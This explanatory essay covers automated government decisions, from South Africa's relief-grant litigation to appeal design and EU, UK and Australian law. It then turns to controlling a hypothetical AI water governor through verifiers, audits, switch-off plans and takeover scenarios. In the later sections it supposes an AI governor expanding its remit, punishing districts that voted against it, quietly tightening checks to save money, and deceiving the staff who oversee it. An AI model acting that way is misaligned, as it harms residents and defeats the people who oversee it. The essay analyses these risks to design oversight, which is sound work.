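### South Africa's relief grant

In South Africa, several of these steps failed together, for millions of people. The government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. It now pays 370 rand a month, about 23 US dollars. In April 2022, new regulations made applications online only and in many cases treated the computer's decision as final, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains on allAfrica. The software checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases for signs of income. Any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money received for somebody else. The databases were out of date, so they probably listed some unemployed people as working.

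Gaffley reports that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, although the government had estimated the target group at about 18.3 million. The income test was also very strict, so the fall does not show that the software wrongly refused 10 million people. But the people it did wrongly refuse had little chance of getting the decision corrected. They could appeal only online, and campaigners estimate that about 14% of eligible people lack internet access, according to SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026).

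For people who did get online, the appeal repeated the checks that had led to the refusal. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports the claimants' figures that the databases wrongly excluded people 33% of the time and that 99% of appeals failed. If both figures are right and apply to the same group, about 330 of every 1,000 people the databases excluded would be eligible, but only about 10 would succeed even if all 1,000 appealed. An official who saw only the 99% figure might conclude that the software was nearly always right.

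The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court, and in January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria ruled that the online-only applications, bank checks and database checks were unlawful. He also found an "ulterior purpose" behind the online system. According to passages of the ruling quoted in Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026), the department and the agency that pays the grant had stayed within budget by using procedural barriers to keep out people who qualified. Kelle Howson, a researcher at the institute, said that the Treasury set the budget without basing it on the number of people in need, and that officials then added the barriers.

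The government appealed. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment, according to Bizcommunity's *Sassa’s R370-a-month grant has its day in the Supreme Court of Appeal*. About nine million people are now approved for the grant, but the institute says the state fails to pay 10 to 15% of them each month.

The National Treasury argues that the country can't afford to comply with the ruling. That may be so, but a government that can't afford a grant can lower the amount or narrow the eligibility rules, which voters can see. Saving the same money through wrong refusals hides the cut from everyone except the people refused, each of whom may think their own case is a mistake. An AI governor with a fixed budget could reach the same result without anyone intending it, if it learned that stricter checks kept spending down and nobody measured how many refusals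 were wrong.

### How many reviewers it takes

Even an honest city may be unable to hear every appeal. The detector wrongly accuses 9,800 households in a single day. If they all appeal and each review takes two hours, the reviews will take 19,600 hours. A full-time reviewer works about 1,600 hours a year, so one day's mistakes would occupy about 12 reviewers for a year.

The number of reviewers the city would need depends on the cause of the errors. If they all come from the register, the detector would wrongly flag the same 9,800 households every day, and the city would have to correct each household's entry only once. If they are random, it would wrongly flag new households every day, and the city would need nearly 4,500 full-time reviewers. The errors would probably be a mix of both, so the city would need to record the cause of each one before it could plan its staffing.

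As with the automatic fines, most people would probably not appeal. If only one in five wrongly penalized households does, the reviews take 3,920 hours and 7,840 wrong penalties stand, yet the appeals office looks efficient. A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that the decisions are right. Some guilty households will also appeal. If one in five of the 19,000 does, their reviews add 7,600 hours and innocent households wait longer.

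AI is likely to increase the number of appeals. Boughey (2026) notes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have already drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. This is partly good for the drought city, because an assistant that writes the family's appeal in a minute removes much of the reason for giving up. But if four in five wrongly accused households appealed instead of one in five, reviewing their appeals would take 15,680 hours.

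Not every case needs two hours, though. Suppose that nine in ten wrong accusations come from the register and that a clerk can correct an entry in five minutes. The 8,820 simple cases would take 735 hours and the other 980 would take 1,960 hours, or about 2,700 hours in total instead of 19,600. Preventing the errors would save more time. The independent second check described earlier would leave 98 wrongly accused households a day, whose reviews would take 196 hours. About 45 reviewers could handle them all year round, even if every error were new. A city that can't afford this many reviewers shouldn't impose automatic penalties.

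### Whether an AI could hear the appeals

If the city let a second AI hear the appeals, its review might not be independent of the first decision. The city might still be tempted, because the AI could take the family's call at any hour, in their own language, read their documents and answer within minutes.

Using a model from another company does not guarantee this. If the reviewer consults the same register, it will also conclude that two people live in the house, however well it reasons. Suppose the reviewing AI corrects 95% of the errors it can detect. If it could detect all 9,800, it would leave 490 households wrongly punished. If half the errors come from a register it trusts, it upholds all 4,900 of those and misses 245 of the rest, so 5,145 wrong penalties stand. The South African appeals had this defect even without AI. The reviewer most needs evidence that the first system did not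 have, and permission to believe that evidence over the register.

An AI reviewer's training and who controls it matter too. If engineers trained it on past appeals, most of which had failed, it would learn that appeals usually fail. If the AI governor could update or replace the reviewer, the governor would in effect be judging its own decisions. Many human reviewers also work for the agency whose decisions they review, and automation bias can lead them to accept the first result. But they can quit, complain to a journalist or join a union, and the AI governor can't update them as it could an AI reviewer.

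One workable compromise would let the reviewing AI grant appeals but not refuse them. Suppose it could approve 8,000 of the 9,800 from documents alone. People would then need 3,600 hours to review the other 1,800, plus time for every violator's appeal that the AI did not grant. Violators would learn which documents it accepted, so inspectors would have to visit a random sample of the households that won their appeals. Most of the AI's uncorrected mistakes would favour the appellant, which would lose the city some water but not leave a family without any.

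### Rights against automated decisions

The European Union has the oldest of the three sets of rules compared here. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the rule behind the Uber fine, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. There are exceptions, such as when a law authorises the decision, but even then the person must be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the result. A routine signature is unlikely to count as human involvement. According to National Law Review, the reviewer needs enough information, authority and ability to depart from the system's recommendation.

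Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened the right. The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the person could not get an explanation, because the bank would not know how the score was calculated, and SCHUFA, which would know, would not have to explain a decision it had not made. If the same reasoning applies within one authority, an AI's proposed fine could count as an automated decision even though an inspector signs it.

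The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned a customer in Austria whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A complicated formula is not enough, but telling the person how different data would have changed the result may be. The family of eight could use an explanation such as "with eight residents, your limit would have been higher". If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

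Britain used to have the same Article 22 but has replaced it. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK's version of the GDPR has required that people affected by a significant decision made by software alone receive information about it and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, the exception Huq discusses, even if the AI strongly influenced the outcome. A minister can define by regulation what counts as meaningful.

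The family could therefore have fewer specific rights because an inspector spent a few minutes on their case. They could still argue in court that the authority failed in its duty to make reasonable inquiries, but a court would usually intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought that its inquiries had given it the necessary information. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this is enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer scrutiny when important rights are at risk. Huq thinks that the existing test can adapt, because officials who rely heavily on a system cannot decide rationally without knowing whether it is reliable. Even if Huq is right, few families would bring such a case over 42 euros.

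The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply even when a person makes the final decision. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that decide on essential public benefits, someone must be able to understand the output and to disregard, override or reverse it. Article 86 also gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision that seriously affects them. The EU has postponed the high-risk requirements, which were due in August 2026, and those for this group of systems will now apply from 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it may be hard to use before then. The right also excludes AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity. If lawyers classed the city's valves this way, the family would have to rely on data protection law for an explanation.

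### What Australia is changing

Australia has no general law on automated decisions, even after Robodebt. The government has tasked the Attorney-General with developing a framework for federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies which significant decisions computer programs make or substantially help to make, according to Mondaq's *Decisions In The Dark No More*. This may include decisions in which a person has the final say, according to HopgoodGanim's *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, and so may cover some cases that the UK safeguards miss. But a privacy policy does not notify people of individual decisions, such as a program cutting off a family's water.

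Applied to the drought city's fine, the three sets of data protection rules would work roughly as follows.

| | Software issues the fine alone | An inspector signs what the software proposes |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Explanation, human intervention and a right to contest | Probably the same, if the inspector relies heavily on the software |
| UK | Information, representations, human intervention and a right to contest | None of these, if the inspector's involvement is meaningful |
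| Australia | A general mention in the privacy policy | The same, if the program substantially helps to make the decision |

Australia has extended automation in its disability insurance scheme, which had 774,456 participants in March 2026 (Parliamentary Library, *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26*, 2026). Parliament passed the change on 19 August 2026 as part of a larger law to control the scheme's costs, according to the scheme's website (NDIS, 2026). The head of the agency that runs the scheme may now arrange for computers to make "evaluative determinations", which involve exercising a discretion, making a judgement or forming a state of mind.

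The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes how this is supposed to work. The head of the agency must publish rules in the form of a decision tree. The answer is always yes in certain objective circumstances and always no in certain others, and a person decides any remaining case. The memorandum gives a harmless example, in which a computer approves a cheap piece of equipment that is on an approved list and fits the participant's existing plan. But the law also allows automatic refusals, so it does not follow the compromise suggested above for AI reviewers.

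Any notice the participant would normally receive must say that a computer took the action. The agency head can replace a wrong result, and the annual report must include information about these replacements. Existing rights to have an independent tribunal reconsider a decision stay the same, because the law treats the computer's action as the agency head's own. But the law creates no new right to tribunal review, so a participant without one can only complain and hope the agency head replaces the result.

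Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, said before the law passed that it would make an automated decision harder to review. The law does not do this on paper, but Santow may turn out to be right in practice. A tribunal can ask an official why they refused a wheelchair, but when a computer has followed a decision tree, there are no reasons beyond the tree itself. The published tree does let a participant see which circumstance led to the refusal and check whether it was true, which is more than aged-care clients had when their tool became binding. Georgia van Toorn, a researcher quoted in the Parliamentary Library's digest, wants the whole system open to scrutiny, including the algorithm's modelling, its classification rules and its training data. The decision tree covers only part of this.

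Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill in September 2026 that would go further. Agencies would have to assess risks and explain automated decisions to the people affected, and they generally could not automate discretionary judgements, according to the machine-written summary on OPAX's bill-tracking page, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). Private members' bills seldom become law without the government's support.

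### Public authorship, reasons and a second look

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, a July 2026 proposal, treats credible appeals as one of three things people need before they will regard rule by AI as rightful. A credible appeal requires an accessible way to challenge a decision, an impartial reviewer and a remedy that changes the outcome. The other two needs are rules written by institutions the community already recognises, such as a parliament, and reasons given by the authority in a form that ordinary people are used to.

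The proposal distinguishes the form of law, such as published and stable rules, from its substance, which is that a community wrote the rules and can contest them. It cites a 2021 study by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that legal form alone made people in China see policies as more legitimate, even online censorship, and that signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. The proposal takes this as a reason to give AI rules a proper legal form quickly, but warns that people will see through procedures that change nothing.

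The Chinese evidence gives some reason to doubt that warning. If published rules can make censorship more acceptable to people who have no independent court to turn to, an appeals office that rejects nearly everyone might also improve an AI governor's reputation, at least among people who never have to use it. If legitimacy is defined by public belief, it is hard to explain what would be wrong with a sham appeals office that won the public's trust, just as it is with approval won by the AI's own messages. The wrong is easier to see in the family's case, because they are still short of water.

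Public authorship of the rules does not make up for the lack of a good appeal. Elected governments were responsible for both Robodebt and the South African grant rules, and in each case people had to go to court to get the errors recognised. A good appeal can't replace public authorship either. It could correct the family's limit, but it would not give the city a say in whether the golf course should have an exemption. For someone facing a wrong penalty, though, the appeal matters most, and it is also what a government can improve fastest, since it needs staff and deadlines rather than a new constitution.

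The proposal's test is whether people can "challenge decisions and sometimes win". This helps spot an appeals office that never changes anything, but a low success rate can also mean that the first decisions were good. To tell which is true, the city could let an independent ombudsman plant errors. Each month, 100 volunteers would receive a fine that the ombudsman knew to be wrong, without knowing in advance which month it would come. The ombudsman would count how many noticed the fine, understood the reason, appealed, and got their money back within a day. If 60 noticed, 30 appealed and 25 won, 83% of appeals would succeed, but 75 of the 100 wrong fines would still stand.

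## Collective control over the power to enforce

When the family of eight wins its appeal, the city corrects one entry in a register. That correction would not stop the AI from taking over the electricity supply, or show whether it closes valves more often in districts that voted against it. Councillors, judges, auditors and engineers have to deal with problems like these, so they need powers they can use in practice.

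### Limits on the AI's remit

The council could begin by writing down what the AI may do, for example set a daily water limit for each household and nothing else. This is hard because water policy overlaps with other subjects. Pumps run on electricity, so the AI might argue, perhaps correctly, that it could save water by scheduling the power supply as well. Rost treats such blurred boundaries as a separate cause of expansion in the AI's powers, alongside crises and councils that hand over more after good results. Each cause needs its own remedy: an independent body to rule on boundaries, a plan for crises, and a mandate that is hard to amend, so that councils can't easily hand over more.

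The independent body must be able to refuse. In the European Union, national parliaments can object that a draft law covers something member states should handle themselves. If enough object, the European Commission has to reconsider the draft, but it may still go ahead. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a draft regulation on workers' right to collective action. The Commission withdrew it, but cited a lack of support among governments. A court whose rulings bind the council would work better, provided someone has standing to bring a case, which the Albanian deputies lacked.

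*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* would let local bodies, such as tenant councils, reject algorithmic tools in their own domain. In the drought, a district could reject the valves this way, but not the limit, because if one district refused to save water, everyone else would have to save more. A district of 10,000 households could accept its share, 3 million litres a day, and choose its own way of staying within it.

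### Expiry dates

Forethought lists expiry dates among the features a government-led AI project should have, and the mandate of two or three summers suggested earlier would have one. The time of year when it expires also matters. If it expired in August, with the reservoir a fifth full, few councillors would vote against renewing it, whatever the AI's record. If it expired in November, after the rain had come, the council could let it lapse for the winter and find out whether its own staff could manage.

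### Separating the decision from the valve

An AI that both sets a limit and closes the valves can enforce a mistaken limit. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda for AI systems that run buildings, proposes putting an independent verifier between the AI's decision and the device that carries it out. The verifier would check each command against rules set by several parties and block any command that breaks them. Some rules would be harder to amend than others.

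In the city, the verifier could be a small program that rejects any command to cut off a hospital's water or to give a household less than 50 litres per person a day. It could be much less capable than the AI, because checking whether a limit is forbidden is far easier than finding the best limit.

Like an AI that hears appeals, the verifier would be of little use if it relied on the same register as the AI governor, or if the governor or its supplier could update the verifier.

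*AgentCity* (2026), a design for economies made up of AI agents, divides power among three branches. Agents make the rules, software carries them out, and people oversee both and control the basic settings, such as the threshold for freezing activity. The overseers see the audit trail and the voting record but can't command the other two branches. This keeps them from taking over, but they must rely on records the other branches produce. A judge could confirm from those records that the AI had followed its procedure in setting 300 litres and still not know how much water was left.

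In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) apply the separation of powers to society as a whole. They treat some AI systems as a fourth actor alongside people, the state and companies, each of which should check the others. They do so because these systems are influential, and do not claim that the systems are persons. But in the drought city, the company best able to check the AI may be the one that sells it.

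### Several signatures

The council could require several people to agree to orders that could do serious harm. Forethought proposes this for autonomous weapons, along with geofencing, which confines a machine to a set area. In the city, cutting off a whole district for more than two hours might need the signatures of the utility's director, the head of the fire service and a judge.

Suppose each of three signatories would approve three wrong orders in ten. If they judge independently, all three will approve only about 3% of wrong orders (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027). If they all read the same summary by the AI, and the same omission misleads them, they could all approve close to 30%. The signatories therefore need separate sources of information.

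The people who share control must also judge whether an order should be carried out. Two American missile officers must act together to launch, but they only confirm that the order is authentic, and the president alone can give it. This protects against a rogue officer but not against a rogue president. Similarly, a judge who checked only that a shut-off order came from the AI would not protect anyone from a wrongful order by the AI.

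### Logs and audits

Signatories, courts and councils all need to know what the AI has done. Forethought wants governments to log their use of AI comprehensively and, in the United States, to treat the logs as federal records, which agencies must by law preserve. Contracts now often forbid the AI company to keep any data, so the company can't check how a government uses its system. Forethought thinks AI systems could be easier to audit than officials, because they write out their reasoning and other AI systems can search the records. This kind of auditing works only if the written reasoning actually led to the decision, which nobody can yet guarantee.

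The council could learn a lot about common mistakes by reading a random sample of the log. If 1% of a million daily limits are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But if someone had used the system to cut off ten journalists, the same sample would have a 0.3% chance of including any of them. With a new sample every day, the council would need about eleven months, on average, to find one.

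For this reason the city would also need a system that automatically flags suspicious behaviour to an outside body, as Forethought recommends. One of its models for this is the US court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that court is an effective check. It rejected only 11 of about 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012, but its presiding judge wrote in 2013 that about a quarter of recent applications had changed substantially in response to its questions.

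Independent auditors can examine the whole system, including cases that nobody complains about. Forethought proposes expanding the capacity of the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, to examine AI in national security. An audit can miss the main problem if its scope is too narrow, as with Taylor Fry's review of the Australian aged-care tool. The city's auditors should choose their own questions, use measurements that the AI doesn't control, and report before the council votes on renewal.

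### Whether anyone could really switch it off

These safeguards depend on the council's threat to suspend or replace an AI that breaks the rules. The mandate can grant the legal power to do this in one sentence, but using that power is much harder, as the US Defense Department found in 2026.

On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, after the contract dispute described earlier. Claude was the first AI model approved for the military's classified networks, and staff had built it into Maven, the Pentagon's platform for organising intelligence. Swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but retraining the people who have learned to rely on the old one takes much longer.

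Many of those people did not want to change. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report, describes staff who were "slow-rolling" the replacement and an agency's chief information officer who planned to delay, hoping for a settlement. Others were doing Claude's work by hand in Excel. The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. A Pentagon memo then allowed exemptions for critical work where "no viable alternative exists", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon*.

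The department missed its August deadline to stop using Claude. About a month later it was still using the model, including in operations against Iran, according to sources cited in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. In October the department confirmed that it had stopped. By then an appeals court had upheld its right to exclude Anthropic, although a California judge had ruled for the company on wider restrictions, as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* explains.

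Other accounts suggest the change was easier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Under Secretary Emil Michael as saying that about 90% of the work had moved by September and that troops preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. Palantir, which runs Maven, reported no operational impact, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). Michael and Palantir both had a stake in the change going well. Still, the department got rid of Claude in under eight months, during a war.

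But it replaced Claude mostly with other AI models, so the episode doesn't show whether it could have managed without AI. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake. If the drought city kept contracts with two suppliers, it could drop either one but would still depend on AI.

To manage without AI, the city needs staff who can still do the work. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study how people lose such skills. In the model, human capability drops suddenly once the AI passes a threshold, and it recovers far more slowly than it fell. Requiring the simulated people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI, equivalent to one day in a five-day week, preserved 92% more capability than the baseline when the AI was highly capable. Nobody has shown that real hydrologists would lose and keep their skills as the model predicts, but the city could easily take the precaution.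 Every Friday, its hydrologists would work out the limit themselves before seeing the AI's figure.

The service also has to continue without the AI. Suppose the reservoir holds 18 billion litres, no rain is due, and households would use 450 million litres a day without a limit. The water would last 40 days. If the city had let its hydrologists go and needed ten weeks to replace them, switching the AI off would mean running out of water before the new staff arrived. But if the valves fell back to a flat limit of 250 litres a day per household, the water would last 72 days, just long enough. The flat limit would be cruder than the AI's, and large families would need a higher one, but having it ready would let the council use its legal power.

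Residents may also prefer to keep the AI. If it has kept the taps running for three summers, voters will blame any councillor who switches it off when the taps next run dry, while those who leave it on will face no blame. A council that renews the AI's mandate every three years because it likes the results is still in control if it could choose not to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts delegation as permanent disempowerment only if people lose both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it. It warns that people could keep formal authority after losing both.

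### Gradual disempowerment

Even a council that could switch off its AI might, over time, have less reason to listen to residents. Jan Kulveit and colleagues made this argument about whole societies in a 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment". Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) reprints the abstract.

Governments and companies serve people partly because voters and customers can punish them, and partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and staff offices. As AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people, institutions will use it and need people less. Elections would continue, but keeping governments responsive would depend more on them. People's losses of influence could also reinforce one another, since economic power shapes culture and politics, which in turn shape the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible,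 even if no AI ever tries to seize power.

Suppose households pay 80% of the drought city's taxes. The council can't let their taps run dry to supply a factory, because people would move away and the city would lose their taxes. If automated data centres came to pay 80% instead, and needed the water for cooling, the council would lose more money by restricting them than by restricting households. It might cut the household limit by a few litres each year, giving a sensible explanation each time. Voters could replace the council, but the new one would have the same financial reason to favour the data centres.

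The economist Tyler Cowen, discussing the paper on Marginal Revolution, asks when humans were ever in control. He points out that any one person already has almost no bargaining power against a society united against them, yet societies rarely unite like this. He expects AI to be fairly decentralised, with many systems checking one another, and doubts that Chinese and American AIs would collude. But the data centres in the example only have to pay more tax than the households, which they can do without colluding.

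Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, argues in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that the most convincing versions of this scenario either require AI that doesn't reliably serve its users or end with a few powerful people in charge. He argues that people would still own the capital that earns income, and governments could tax anything AIs earned. Leaders with truthful AI advisers would see the danger coming and could cooperate to prevent it. He adds that handing decisions to AI that serves people well might be good for them, and that a slow process leaves time to respond.

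Davidson is probably right that power would end up with a few people before it ended up with nobody. This would not help the family of eight, who would probably not be among those few. People may also fail to use the time they have to respond, just as governments have done too little about climate change despite decades of clear warnings.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual decline include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out organised opposition and open conflict. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause social upheaval before the AI arrives. These are good reasons to doubt that a decline would be smooth, but resistance works best while rulers still need the people who resist, so it would have to come early. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions another assumption, that institutions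 serve people well enough today for them to notice and correct a decline. If institutions don't, people might not find out that a decline was under way.

### A city run by mice

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that legal authority over AIs far more capable than people would not last. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a city where mice make all the big decisions by running over a board marked with options. The mice own most of the property, and the law requires the human residents to obey them. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would end up with nearly all the power. They think the arrangement is so unstable that one can predict this without knowing when or how it would happen.

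Child monarchs were a milder version of this city, because they held formal authority over far more capable adults. Edward V of England became king at 12 in April 1483, and his uncle, who was supposed to protect him, had taken the throne by the end of June. Louis XIV of France became king at four, survived a civil war during his childhood, and ruled in person from 1661. Such authority can therefore last for a while. But regents know that a child king will grow up, and rival nobles may have their own reasons to defend him, whereas the mice would never become more capable.

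Unlike the mice, who did not make the humans, engineers make AI systems and can train them to accept correction. Motives can matter more than ability. Babies can't force their parents to do anything, but parents still get up at night to feed them. However, as explained in the discussion of superintelligence, nobody can guarantee that this training would work on a system able to get around it.

Several competing AIs might uphold the law, including people's rights, because each feared the others. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AIs could respect one another's property and ignore people's, just as nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs. AIs might also be able to make deals that people would lack the skill to take part in, by first inspecting one another's minds or by building a new AI that both sides trusted. For the drought city, a second AI from another company would be a useful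 check as long as hydrologists could tell which was right when the two disagreed.

The mice in the story have no leverage, because the humans do everything. People could retain some leverage by keeping the means of enforcement out of the AI's control. The AI would publish the limit, and the utility's staff would send it to the valves over a network that the AI couldn't reach. The staff could also open the mains by hand.

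An AI could still deceive or persuade the staff, and it would probably succeed if it were as far ahead of people as people are of mice. But the arrangement would be a real safeguard against an AI whose work people can still check. It would cause little delay in a drought, because a limit that changes once a day leaves time for a person to send it. Emergencies such as a burst main, when minutes matter, would create pressure to give it up. In those cases, the city could let the AI order a cut directly and have the valves return to their earlier setting after two hours unless an engineer confirmed the change.
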